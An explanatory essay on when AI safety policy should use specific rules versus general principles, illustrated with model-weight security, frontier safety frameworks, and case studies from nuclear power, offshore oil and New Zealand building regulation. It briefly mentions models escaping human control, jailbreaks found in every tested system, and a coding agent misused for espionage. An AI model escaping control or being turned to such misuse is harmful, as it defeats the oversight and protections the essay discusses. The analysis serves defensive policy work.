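# Specific Safeguards and General Principles in AI Safety Policy

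## What is the difference between a specific safeguard and a general principle?

AI safety policy consists of company commitments, technical standards and laws meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. Most of it concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, and the few companies that train them. The harms include help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. To lower these risks, developers adopt safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures such as a filter against misuse or a limit on who can copy a model. Policy writers also call them controls or mitigations.

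A specific rule names the action or control, so an inspector can check compliance without judging whether the rule achieved its aim. A general principle sets an aim or outcome and leaves the developer to choose the means. A process requirement obliges the developer to plan, assess, document or report, without fixing the controls or the result. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give a speed limit of 70 miles per hour as an example of a specific rule, and an instruction to "drive at a reasonable speed" as an example of a general principle. To extend their example, a process requirement would oblige a haulage firm to write down a speed policy and keep to it.

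### One aim in four versions

Preventing the theft of a model's weights is a good test case because lawmakers and researchers have written down this aim at every level of detail. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and together they make up the trained model. The research organisation RAND explains why they deserve protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the thief can run it without filters or monitoring. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irretrievably.

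The European Union's AI Act states the aim in its least detailed form. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, a law firm's copy of the text, requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" (roughly, frontier models) to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 115*, part of the accompanying explanatory text, lists model theft among the dangers and mentions general kinds of protection, such as operational security and access controls, but neither passage settles what "adequate" means.

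A drafter can narrow the principle by naming the attacker whom the defences must stop. This requires a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a harm, by what route, and with what resources. RAND built one from interviews with 32 experts and a search for real attacks on digital systems. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a co-author's security company, Irregular, it covers 38 distinct routes of attack and attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded nation states. RAND then defined five security levels. *Security*, a presentation published by FAR.AI, describes them by the attackers a developer can fend off: amateurs at level 1, cybercrime syndicates or insiders at level 3, and, at level 5, a nation state that has made the developer a priority target. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at a technical standard for level 5,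 starts from the goal of stopping such a nation state and works back to requirements.

A requirement in this form might read, "the weights must be safe from a cybercrime syndicate." This is still a general principle because it names no control, but someone could test it by hiring a team with roughly a syndicate's skills and seeing whether they get in. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later study of how to protect research ideas, calls its levels "conditional rather than prescriptive". The levels describe the protection that a given attacker would probably call for, but don't tell a company to adopt it.

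The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a process requirement. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The clause does not list security practices or specify an attacker that the developer must defend against. A developer that honestly described weak protections and then kept to them would comply with the clause as written. The UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* also has a process requirement, under which developers and operators are to analyse the threats to their systems and review that analysis regularly.

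The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary document that companies can sign to help show they comply with the AI Act, contains specific rules. Signatories agree to keep a secure internal registry of every device and location that holds unreleased weights. They agree to encrypt the weights in transit and in storage with at least 256-bit security, and to store the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip built for that purpose. They also agree to check at least every six months who and what has permission to access the weights.

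| Version | What the developer must do | Who decides what is adequate | When | How an inspector judges compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare principle | Protect the weights adequately | The developer, subject to the regulator's later view | When the developer acts, and again at review | Case by case, against the risk |
| Outcome with a named attacker | Keep the weights safe from a cybercrime syndicate | The drafter picks the attacker, the developer picks the defences | Partly at drafting, partly when the developer acts | By testing or arguing whether that attacker would fail |
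| Process requirement | Write, publish and follow a plan for securing the weights | The developer | When the developer writes or revises the plan | By comparing conduct with the plan |
| Specific rule | Encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security | The drafter | At drafting | By inspecting the encryption |

Schuett and colleagues draw the same contrast between the two extremes. Policymakers decide what a specific rule requires when they draft it, and the regulator has little discretion afterwards. With a principle, the company decides what is required as it interprets and applies the principle, and the regulator has considerable discretion in judging whether the company's conduct complies.

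A competent inspector can check compliance with the encryption rule by confirming the strength of the encryption, without assessing the threat from hackers. But encryption in storage does not stop a thief who reads the weights from the memory of a running server, or an employee with valid credentials, and the Code has separate entries for both. A developer could therefore follow the encryption rule and still have its weights stolen, or protect them well by some other method and be in breach.

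### The spectrum between rule and principle

Few real documents are entirely specific or entirely general. Schuett and colleagues place requirements on a spectrum and rate each one separately, because a single rating for a whole regime would oversimplify it. They put the security of model weights somewhere in the middle, since good security depends heavily on the details of a company's systems, but national-security experts know enough about theft to write fairly prescriptive guidance. Toner and Fist had reached a similar view when writing up a series of workshops in 2023. They thought most detailed duties on frontier developers were premature, but judged protection against theft perhaps the closest to ready, because existing standards for ordinary software security carry over.

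One chapter of the European Commission's Code covers almost the whole range from general principles to specific safeguards. Its security commitment repeats the AI Act's phrase about an adequate level of protection. Signatories then define a "Security Goal" that names the threat actors they mean to stop. They choose these actors themselves, but must include both outsiders and insiders. The Code also sets a process requirement: signatories must document their defences in a report to the EU's AI Office and explain how these meet the goal. An appendix pairs specific controls with objectives, such as encryption to prevent unauthorised access to weights in transit. Even the encryption entry contains the words "as appropriate", and a signatory may replace a control with another that achieves the same objective if it justifies the change in its report. The controls are therefore closer to defaults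 than to specific rules, because a company can use the general principle behind a control to argue for an alternative.

### Layers of requirements

Requirements also come in layers. Legislation, which a parliament passes, is at the top. Regulation, which here means rules that a government agency issues, is next. (The EU calls the AI Act a Regulation, but it is legislation in this sense.) Technical standards come third. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization write them, and companies mostly follow them by choice. The company's own safety framework is at the bottom. This is a published document on how the developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models.

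Schuett and colleagues, whose lowest layer is standards, hold that each layer is more specific than the one it builds on. This is partly a matter of definition, because people write the lower layer to fill in the upper one. It is also practical, because companies have much of the knowledge of what works and legislation usually takes the longest to change. But standards bodies that need consensus among many parties can be slow too.

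Europe's rules on weights follow this pattern. Article 55 states the general principle and allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The Code adds specific controls and commits each signatory to adopt its own framework. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The more detailed documents can also have legal effects. A company that follows a standard from an officially appointed European body gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat it as meeting the law until someone shows otherwise. The Code states that adherence to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

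The published text of a framework can be an exception to this pattern, particularly on theft. Details of a company's defences are useful to thieves, and the California law lets a developer redact its published framework to protect its cybersecurity. The public version can therefore be vaguer than the standard above it, however specific the internal version is.

### The if-then form

Safety frameworks commonly take an if-then form. If a model reaches a specified level of ability, called a capability threshold, the developer must apply further safeguards. Schuett and colleagues list four usual parts: the thresholds, a commitment to test models for dangerous capabilities, a protocol that matches safeguards to test results, and a commitment to pause development and deployment if the developer cannot put those safeguards in place. They trace the form to METR, a group that evaluates AI models.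 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, based its version on the biosafety levels of American laboratories, which require stricter containment for more dangerous biological agents. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised policies of this type.

Public rules have since adopted this form. Large developers in California must describe their thresholds and the mitigations they apply based on assessment results. Signatories of the EU Code set measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and outline the safeguards each tier would require.

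In an if-then commitment on model weights, a developer might promise that if testing shows a model can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon, it will secure the weights against cybercrime syndicates before going further. Both the condition and the response can be specific or general. Recognising "expert-level help" takes judgment, so a score on a named test would be a more specific condition. "Secure against syndicates" leaves the means open, whereas requiring a registry and 256-bit encryption would specify them. A framework with numbered levels and firm commitments can therefore look like a set of rules and still leave the hard decisions to the week in which a new model arrives.

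Laws often rely on a cruder trigger, the compute threshold, which is the amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model. California's lawmakers define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Under the AI Act, a model above 10^25 operations counts as posing systemic risk unless the provider successfully contests it. These thresholds are specific rules that stand in for a general idea that is itself unsettled. Toner and Fist point out that "frontier" can mean the current cutting edge, which moves, or any model above some level of danger, which would eventually include models far behind the best. A fixed amount of computation doesn't exactly match either meaning. In a statement carried by the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code said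 they had assumed that the duties would reach only 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years.

Choosing between rules and principles is unusually hard for AI because threats and defences both change within months. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), noted that abilities can appear suddenly in new models, and that fine-tuning, added tools or better prompts can give an old model new abilities, so a threat model can become outdated while the product stays the same. Users also keep finding ways around the refusals that developers train into models, and thieves have more reason to try to steal models as they become more valuable. Signatories to the EU Code normally update the report on their most capable models every six months, while the chairs suggested reviewing the Code itself about every two years,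 except in emergencies. A control named in the Code might therefore have to remain effective through four of those reports before anyone rewrites it. The word "adequate" would not need rewriting, but somebody would have to work out again what it means at each report.

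## When is a specific rule better than a general principle?

With a specific rule, the drafter works out in advance what safe conduct consists of, while a general principle leaves that work to the developer and regulator. Much of the theory of regulation concerns which arrangement costs less and which leads to fewer mistakes.

### The cost of writing and the cost of applying

The usual economic framing of this question comes from Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). ("Standard" here is the American legal term for a general principle, not a technical standard of the kind ISO publishes.) A rule costs more to write than a principle, because lawmakers must find out in advance which conduct is acceptable and then agree on it, but it costs less to apply. Each company must interpret a principle for itself, often with paid advice, and whoever judges the company must interpret it again. A rule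 is therefore the better choice for situations that arise often, while lawmakers would waste money settling the details of rare ones in advance.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a rule costs $10 million to write and $0.1 million per application, while a principle costs $2 million to write and $0.6 million per application. After N applications, the rule has cost 10 + 0.1N million dollars and the principle 2 + 0.6N million. The totals are equal at N = 16, when each has cost $11.6 million. The principle is $5.5 million cheaper after 5 applications, and the rule is $17 million cheaper after 50.

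That calculation assumes that the rule remains useful indefinitely. Suppose instead that people apply it n times a year and that new methods of attack make it useless after L years. They will apply it n × L times in all. Each application saves $0.5 million compared with the principle, but drafting the rule costs $8 million more, so the rule saves money overall only if n × L is greater than 16.

The European figures from the previous section, 5 to 15 providers reporting every six months, give a rough idea of n for frontier AI. If each report counts as one application, n is between 10 and 30. A rule must last more than 19 months to pay for itself at 10 applications a year, and a little over six months at 30. Even with five providers, a control that worked for the roughly two years suggested between reviews of the EU's Code would pay for itself, with a net gain of only $2 million, but one that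 attackers defeated within a year would not.

The threshold rises if drafters have to keep replacing the rule. Each replacement costs another $10 million, so each new version needs more than 20 applications to do better than a principle that is already paid for. If drafters can instead update the rule for $3 million, the new version needs just over six. The cost of revising a rule therefore matters as much here as how long the rule lasts.

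Kaplow adds that companies are more likely to act on a rule than on a principle whose content becomes clear only after they have acted, because finding out what the rule requires costs them less. This can justify a rule even when a principle would cost less to administer. Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and principles from the choice between simple and complex law. A rule can contain hundreds of distinctions, and a judge can apply a principle crudely, so some complaints about rules are really about simple rules.

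For frontier AI, the example omits the largest potential loss, which is the damage from a stolen model. Losing a frontier model would be far worse than spending a few million dollars on drafting, and the harm a thief could do with it would be worse still. A requirement that is cheap to write and apply is therefore not worth the savings if it demands the wrong thing.

### Rules that catch too much or too little

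A rule is over-inclusive if it covers conduct its purpose gives no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive if it misses conduct its purpose gives reason to regulate. A compute threshold can be both, since it may cover a harmless model that took a lot of computation to train and miss a dangerous one that took less.

*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) examines the problem through the age limit of 60 that American regulators had set for airline pilots. Diver imagines a policymaker who wants pilots to retire when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. The policymaker could bar anyone over 60, bar anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", or publish tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements, and disqualify pilots with certain combinations.

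Diver judges such wordings by three qualities. A wording is transparent if its words have a settled meaning for the people who use it, accessible if they can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results the policymaker wanted. The age limit is transparent and accessible, but it grounds healthy pilots of 61 and lets some dangerous pilots of 55 keep flying. The "unreasonable risk" version seems closest to the aim, but different people will interpret it differently. The tables might sort pilots accurately but would be laborious to use.

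Revising either the rule or the principle tends to bring back the same difficulties. A drafter could soften the age limit by exempting fit pilots over 60, but must then define "fit". "Reasonably healthy" is vague, while requiring pilots to lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. Adding factors such as age, alertness and experience to the principle helps little unless the drafter also says how much each one counts.

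Schuett and colleagues say that principles are usually neither over- nor under-inclusive. But Diver argues that a vague principle may fit its purpose on paper and still catch the wrong cases because people misapply it. More precise wording reduces mistakes in application but introduces mistakes in drafting. Diver's account seems better for frontier AI, where the people who first interpret a word like "adequate" work for a company that wants to release its model.

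Diver argues that no single level of precision suits every requirement, because the drawbacks that matter most differ from one setting to another. The right-hand column below extends the argument to frontier AI.

| Cost | When it matters most | Wording it favours | Possible AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The conduct is harmful and easy to hide | Clear and simple | Reporting a serious incident |
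| Misclassification | Catching or missing the wrong case is very costly | Flexible, or very detailed | Deciding whether a new model is safe to release |
| Application | There are many cases, or many scattered inspectors | Clear and simple | Deciding which models the law covers |
| Agreement among drafters | Many people with different values must approve the text | Vague | "An adequate level of cybersecurity protection" |

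The last row is partly a warning that a legislature may choose a vague phrase because all its members can vote for it, whether or not the vagueness serves the law's purpose.

Diver also explains why officials write vaguer tests for granting licences than for banning conduct. Officials make relatively few licensing decisions, and each is a prediction about something large and complicated. A developer's decision to release a frontier model is similar. The developer's duty to report an incident is closer to an ordinary command, so the law can reasonably apply a general principle to a company's releases and a specific rule to its incident reports.

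### How principles can fail

Supporters of principles-based regulation call it flexible, while critics call it lax. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008), which draws mainly on finance, identifies seven paradoxes that help explain how both can be right. The paradoxes concern interpretation, communication, compliance, enforcement, internal management, ethics and trust.

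A broadly worded principle can acquire an exact meaning if companies and regulators come to read it the same way. In Diver's pilot example, the principle would be as transparent as the age limit if everyone in aviation took "unreasonable risk" to mean "over 60". A principle can also make it easier for the two sides to discuss a law's purpose, or harder if each reads the words differently. Principles let companies choose different ways to comply, but nervous companies often copy their competitors because that is easiest to defend. This may partly explain why AI developers' safety frameworks are similar, although many of them also started from METR's model.

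Companies ignore a principle that nobody enforces, but if the regulator punishes them under interpretations they could not have predicted, they demand detailed rules, which then replace the principle. Inside the company, the freedom to design controls can overload the staff who have to design them. It can lead managers to ask what is right, or to ask only what they could defend. Black gives most weight to trust. Principles can build trust between regulator and company, but they work only if there is already a good deal of it.

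Black (2010) observed in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* that the reputation of principles-based regulation had suffered severely after the financial crisis, but that detailed rules had not fared much better. So the crisis is poor evidence for simply replacing one with the other.

### Regulating the plan

A regulator who can neither name the right control nor measure the result can instead regulate how the company plans. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, compare three points at which the state can step in. Technology-based regulation prescribes what a company does, as a specific rule would. Performance-based regulation sets the result, as a principle with a measurable outcome would. Management-based regulation is a process requirement under which the company must analyse its own risks and make a plan to control them.

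The best type of regulation depends on how similar the companies are and what the regulator can observe. If the companies are much alike, the regulator can require a control that suits them all. If it can measure results cheaply, it can set a target and let each company decide how to meet it. Planning requirements are most useful where companies differ and results are hard to measure. Coglianese and Lazer drew on cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection.

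Severe AI risk has the second of these features in an extreme form. A year without a catastrophe is very weak evidence that a developer's safeguards were adequate, because catastrophes would be rare even with inadequate safeguards. It is less clear whether severe AI risk has the first feature. There are few frontier developers and their systems have much in common, which suggests that some shared controls would fit, particularly for ordinary security. Their models and deployment methods differ more, so a plan makes more sense for deciding how to test a new model than for deciding whether to keep a register of its copies.

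Planning requirements are not easy for the state to administer. Coglianese and Lazer noted in a 2001 working paper that such requirements move discretion from the regulator to the company. Their later article adds that the regulator must intervene at several stages of production and cope with uncertainty about what "good management" is. An official who checks only that a plan exists learns little about the risk.

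### A framework for frontier AI

Schuett and colleagues turned this literature into a procedure for policymakers, with two sets of four questions. The first set puts an upper limit on how specific a requirement should be, and the second helps policymakers decide whether legislators, regulators or standards bodies should supply the detail.

| Purpose | Question | How the answer counts |
|---|---|---|
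| Setting the limit | How well do people understand the risks? | A clear, stable account of how harm happens allows specific rules |
| Setting the limit | Is it clear what conduct would reduce them? | Established practices that suit every company allow specific rules |
| Setting the limit | How important is legal certainty? | The more it matters, the stronger the case for specific rules, as a rule of thumb |
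| Setting the limit | Do companies' incentives match the aim? | A poor match calls for specific rules or close oversight |
| Choosing the author | Who has the expertise and information? | Bodies without them should not write detailed rules |
| Choosing the author | How often will the text need updating, and how hard is that? | Frequent changes favour a body that can act quickly |
| Choosing the author | Do the authors' own incentives match the aim? | Industry control of a standards body favours the regulator |
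| Choosing the author | Can the higher body oversee the lower one? | It should delegate more readily if it can supervise the work or take it back |

Schuett and colleagues applied the questions to nine safety practices that the British government had listed in 2023. They found that reporting information about models called for fairly specific rules. Governments know roughly which categories of information they want, and developers already publish model cards, which are short documents describing a model and its limits. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold information, so there is reason not to let them decide what a report contains. There is also a case for having regulators write the rules, because regulators in many fields routinely collect information, and Schuett and colleagues think industry is less likely to sway them than to sway a standards body.

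Schuett and colleagues favoured mostly general rules for preventing misuse, because they expected the best methods to change. Methods include reviewing usage logs, restricting access, and filtering what users type and what the model produces. For several years developers had mainly used human feedback on models' answers to teach them to refuse harmful requests, but newer research suggested that changing a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. A rule requiring the older method could have tied developers to the weaker one. Schuett and colleagues therefore advised standards bodies to set objectives rather than name techniques. One such objective is a given level of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals.

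The other seven practices fall between these two. Channels for reporting ordinary software flaws and labels that identify AI-generated material can be fairly specific because other fields have methods to borrow. Security is in the middle. Capability thresholds, tests for dangerous abilities, safety research and the screening of training data should stay fairly general for now.

The overall recommendation has three parts. Policymakers should first require developers to follow high-level principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, and add specific rules where they already can. Regulators and independent third parties should then closely monitor developers' compliance. This might involve powers to investigate, officials based permanently in developers' offices, and a safety case before each release, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for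 a stated use. Governments should also urgently build regulators' expertise. The requirements should become more specific as good practices emerge and regulators become more capable.

### Testing the seven assumptions

Schuett and colleagues published this advice in 2024 and based it on seven assumptions, lettered A to G. Later events support some of these assumptions better than others.

Assumption A, that people understand the risks of frontier AI poorly and that these risks change quickly, has held up well. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its third level of safeguards without having established that the model needed them, because it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological risk with its ChatGPT agent in July. Each company had written its own threshold and had full access to its own model, but neither could say with confidence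 whether its model had crossed the threshold. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations.

Assumption B is that many safety practices are still immature. This is now less true of security than of preventing misuse. The EU's Code of July 2025 lists security controls detailed enough to inspect, and its drafters could borrow most of them from ordinary computer security. Defences against jailbreaks are less mature. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in December 2025 that it had found jailbreaks with broad effect in every system it had tested, although some systems had become much harder to break.

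Assumption C, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, holds for techniques that require deep access to a model. Anthropic, for example, developed the filters in its 2025 safeguards. But outsiders supplied much of the structure around such techniques. METR devised the if-then form of safety framework, and RAND the five security levels. Policymakers writing rules about threats and organisation can therefore look beyond the companies for expertise.

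The evidence for assumption D, that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, grew in 2025. In April OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements, under stated conditions, if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That may be a reasonable response to competition, but competitive pressure is unrelated to how dangerous OpenAI's own model is. In July xAI released Grok 4 but didn't publish a model card for it until August. Some evidence points the other way, since Anthropic accepted the burden of stricter safeguards before it was sure they were necessary.

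Assumption E is that regulators have limited expertise and information. This still fairly describes bodies with legal powers. The UK institute has considerable technical skill, but it is not a regulator and depends on developers' cooperation. Its American counterpart, which the government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, also works largely through voluntary agreements. In the EU, duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but under the original timetable the European Commission could not fine providers for another year.

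This delay also left little evidence for testing assumption F, in which Schuett and colleagues suppose that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. In the EU, independent experts led the drafting of fairly detailed controls a year before the Commission could penalise anybody for inadequate ones. This showed that writing rules with outside expertise was feasible. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, provides no better test, because officials can enforce much of it without deciding whether a developer's framework is good enough.

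Finally, assumption G is that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. The largest clearly have the money to do so. Meta gave legal uncertainty as one of its reasons for declining to sign the EU Code in July 2025, but a company of that size can bear the uncertainty even if it objects to it. The assumption will weaken if the law reaches smaller companies, as it could in Europe if hundreds of models pass the compute threshold. California's lawmakers limited the problem by reserving the heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

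### The case for more rules now

Among the assumptions that have held up best, poorly understood risks favour principles, but misaligned incentives and inexpert regulators make principles dangerous without close supervision. This is why Schuett and colleagues combined their principles with oversight and new regulatory capacity. A government that adopts the principles but postpones the oversight and capacity lets each developer decide for itself what risk is acceptable.

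The break-even example leaves out this danger because it assumes that somebody pays the $0.6 million each time the principle needs applying. A regulator without the staff or the money will not make the assessment, and the principle will look cheap because nobody is using it. An inspector with modest training can check that a developer keeps a register of every copy of a model's weights, but judging a safety case for a new model takes specialists, and most of them work for the companies.

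Incentives strengthen the case for specific rules. A company knows much better than its regulator what a safeguard would cost, and can exaggerate that cost when arguing about what is reasonable. A fixed rule leaves less room for that argument. Schuett and colleagues reply that poor incentives don't clearly favor either approach, because a company that would stretch a principle would also look for loopholes in a rule. This is true, but evading a rule can leave more protection in place than evading a principle. A developer that does the bare minimum under an encryption rule has still encrypted its weights, while one that interprets "adequate" to mean its present practice has changed nothing. The objection is stronger where a rule diverts money and attention from a better safeguard.

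Vague duties can also fail in court. Diver cites a 1980 Oregon case in which a state board had revoked a dentist's licence for "unprofessional conduct". The court held that the board had no grounds for this, because neither the statute nor any rule had defined the phrase or forbidden what the dentist did. An AI developer penalised for an "unacceptable" risk could make a similar argument. Undefined standards are an old concern in American administration. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, has generally favoured precision. For instance, it urged the securities regulator to put the policies it applied in certain decisions into rules "to the maximum feasible extent".

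None of this justifies detailed rules for everything. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a mainly rule-based regime might specify permitted training procedures, forbid certain capabilities, and perhaps cap the computation used in training. They would prefer such a regime if adequate safeguards existed and policymakers could state them, if people outside the companies could innovate about as well as those inside, and if legal certainty were a main goal. The first condition is still not met for most of frontier safety, as the trouble with biological thresholds in 2025 illustrates.

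The case for narrow rules is much stronger when they cover matters that change slowly, such as deadlines for reporting incidents, registers of model copies, regular reviews of who can reach the weights, and access for outside testers. Such rules would not make a model safe, but they would give a weak regulator something to enforce while it learned to judge harder questions. Under the invented figures above, a reporting rule that companies applied only four times a year would break even after four years, and there is little reason to expect it to become obsolete before then. A rule that named a particular misuse filter would be worthwhile only if developers applied it more than sixteen times before someone found a way around the filter.

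## What happened in other industries that chose one or the other?

Several industries have moved from specific rules towards general principles, and one of the cases below moved partly the other way. Their records offer only a rough test of the theory. Governments usually rewrote the requirements after a disaster, when companies were also spending more on safety and officials were watching them more closely, so it is hard to tell which change produced the results.

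### American nuclear power

In the 1970s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relied mainly on detailed engineering requirements. Designers had to show that a plant would survive a fixed set of accidents, the best known being the sudden rupture of a large cooling pipe. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 began with a smaller failure, a relief valve that stuck open. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made much the same mistake when the same kind of valve stuck open, but they recovered in time, and nobody passed the warning on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

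The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that regulations alone could not make plants safe, and that rules as long and complex as the NRC's could work against safety. The NRC first responded by adding more rules, on matters such as operator training and control-room instruments. It took another two decades to move to "risk-informed" oversight, in which officials estimate how likely and how harmful different accidents are and direct their attention accordingly. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) describes the inspection system the NRC introduced in 2000. Inspectors began to concentrate on the largest risks and on plants with poor records, and to track indicators such as unplanned shutdowns. Supervision remained heavy, with baseline inspections alone taking about 5,000 hours a year at a typical two-reactor plant.

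Safety did improve. Events that the NRC classed as significant fell from roughly one per reactor per year in the late 1980s to fewer than 0.1 by the late 1990s. But most of that improvement came before the 2000 reform, so the reform cannot explain it. The detailed rules added after 1979, better training, and longer experience with the same machines may all have helped. The industry had also set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because every utility knew that a second meltdown anywhere could close all their plants.

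According to May, 60 percent of the NRC staff who answered questions about the new approach expected it to reduce safety margins. Their concern gained some support in 2002 at Davis-Besse, the same plant that had produced the unheeded warning in 1977. Workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold the pressure. The plant's performance indicators had all been in the best category, and the NRC had let it postpone an inspection, partly because of a risk estimate. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman at the time, argued against assessing any plant's safety culture separately because a poor culture would show up in the indicators or in routine inspections, but at Davis-Besse neither revealed it until the hole was nearly through the lid.

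The nuclear record supports a gradual change of approach under a strong regulator, but AI developers could not copy the method directly. The NRC could estimate risks because it oversaw 103 commercial plants, many of which had been running for decades. Nobody has comparable data on frontier models, which developers replace within months. May also notes that even in nuclear power, it is extremely hard to gauge with these methods whether security is adequate. Thieves and terrorists, unlike valves, look for ways around the safety system, and much of AI safety concerns people like them.

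### British offshore oil

On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The platform had a permit system meant to pass on this information, but the crews weren't following it properly. Gas escaped and ignited, and pipelines from neighbouring platforms then fed the fire.

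At the time, the Department of Energy both regulated offshore safety, largely through detailed rules on equipment and procedures, and promoted oil production. One of its inspectors had visited Piper Alpha the month before and missed the weakness in the permit system. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in 1990, and the government accepted them all. Responsibility for offshore safety passed to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had no role in promoting oil. Regulations made in 1992 required each operator to write a safety case for its installation and have the HSE accept it before running the platform. Britain already had some experience with this approach. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

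Some specific rules remained after the reform. In 1989, before Cullen had reported, the government required emergency shut-off valves on pipelines to platforms. The disaster had made the need for the valves obvious, they suited almost every platform, and an inspector could see whether one was there. Safety cases were better suited to problems that varied by platform, such as how a crew would reach shelter from smoke.

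British waters have not had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha. This is limited evidence that the new rules work, because such disasters were rare under the old rules too. Oil and gas leaks are more informative because they are far more common and a large explosion usually begins with one. The HSE counted 61 major or significant leaks in 2008–09 and 85 in 2009–10, so the safety-case regime had not produced steady improvement. An HSE inspection campaign between 2004 and 2007 had also found that many operators were maintaining safety-critical equipment poorly. But officials could see these problems and press companies about them without waiting for another disaster.

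Nobody can separate the effect of safety cases from that of the new regulator, or from that of the money companies spent after the disaster, much of it before the 1992 regulations. Britain is sometimes compared with the United States, where the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 people in 2010 under a more prescriptive regime. The presidential commission on that disaster recommended something closer to the British approach, but one disaster in each country is weak evidence for ranking the two regimes.

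A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had not dealt with the hazard that caused the fire, and an independent review in 2009 found that the people preparing it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that only confirm what their writers already believed. An AI developer could produce such a document if it writes its safety case after deciding to release the model. The offshore regime partly guarded against this because the HSE could reject a safety case and keep the platform shut.

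### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand went further than Britain in replacing detailed rules, and did much less to check the results. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* explains that the government adopted a performance-based building code, in force from January 1993, to encourage innovation and efficiency. Builders no longer had to use prescribed methods if they could meet the code's objectives some other way. The problem was checking whether they did. According to May, developers could take their plans to the local authority or to a private certifier, whose word the authority had to accept. The Building Act didn't require inspections during construction, and the code said little about how a building should keep out moisture.

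Builders adopted cheaper wall systems, including flat panels and synthetic stucco, which could let in water and trap it. Neither the local authorities nor the private certifiers could reliably judge these systems. Some authorities also wanted to attract development, and a developer who disliked one approver could go to another. May calls the result a race to the bottom in approval standards. Symptoms appeared in the mid-1990s, but the problem became a national scandal only in 2002. Early reports suggested that up to 18,000 homes were affected, and the estimated cost grew as more damage was discovered. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate of NZ$11.3 billion, and other estimates ran as high as NZ$33 billion.

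Zuccollo and Hensen dispute the view, common in earlier reviews, that the performance-based code was to blame for New Zealand's leaky houses. Similar walls leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where the codes were more prescriptive. The fashion for houses without eaves contributed, because their walls get wetter. So did a change to a specific standard during the 1990s, when New Zealand began to allow wall frames made of untreated pine, which rots quickly once wet. May concludes that leaks would probably have occurred under the old rules too, but that somebody would very likely have noticed and dealt with them before they became a crisis. Vancouver, for example, stopped the use of the suspect cladding until Canada had updated its code.

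The comparison with Canada fits May's account but can't prove it. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* points to a related weakness, which is that local authorities carried out the policy separately, with weak feedback loops, so news of failures spread slowly. In 2004 New Zealand's parliament passed a new Building Act that tightened oversight of builders and approvals but kept the performance-based code.

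The closest parallel in AI is outside evaluation. If developers can choose who assesses their models, and the assessors depend on them for work, a vague standard encourages the same race to the bottom. The parallel is weaker on timing and repair, because a rotten wall takes years to fail and a builder can usually replace it, but nobody can recall a stolen model.

### British banks before 2008

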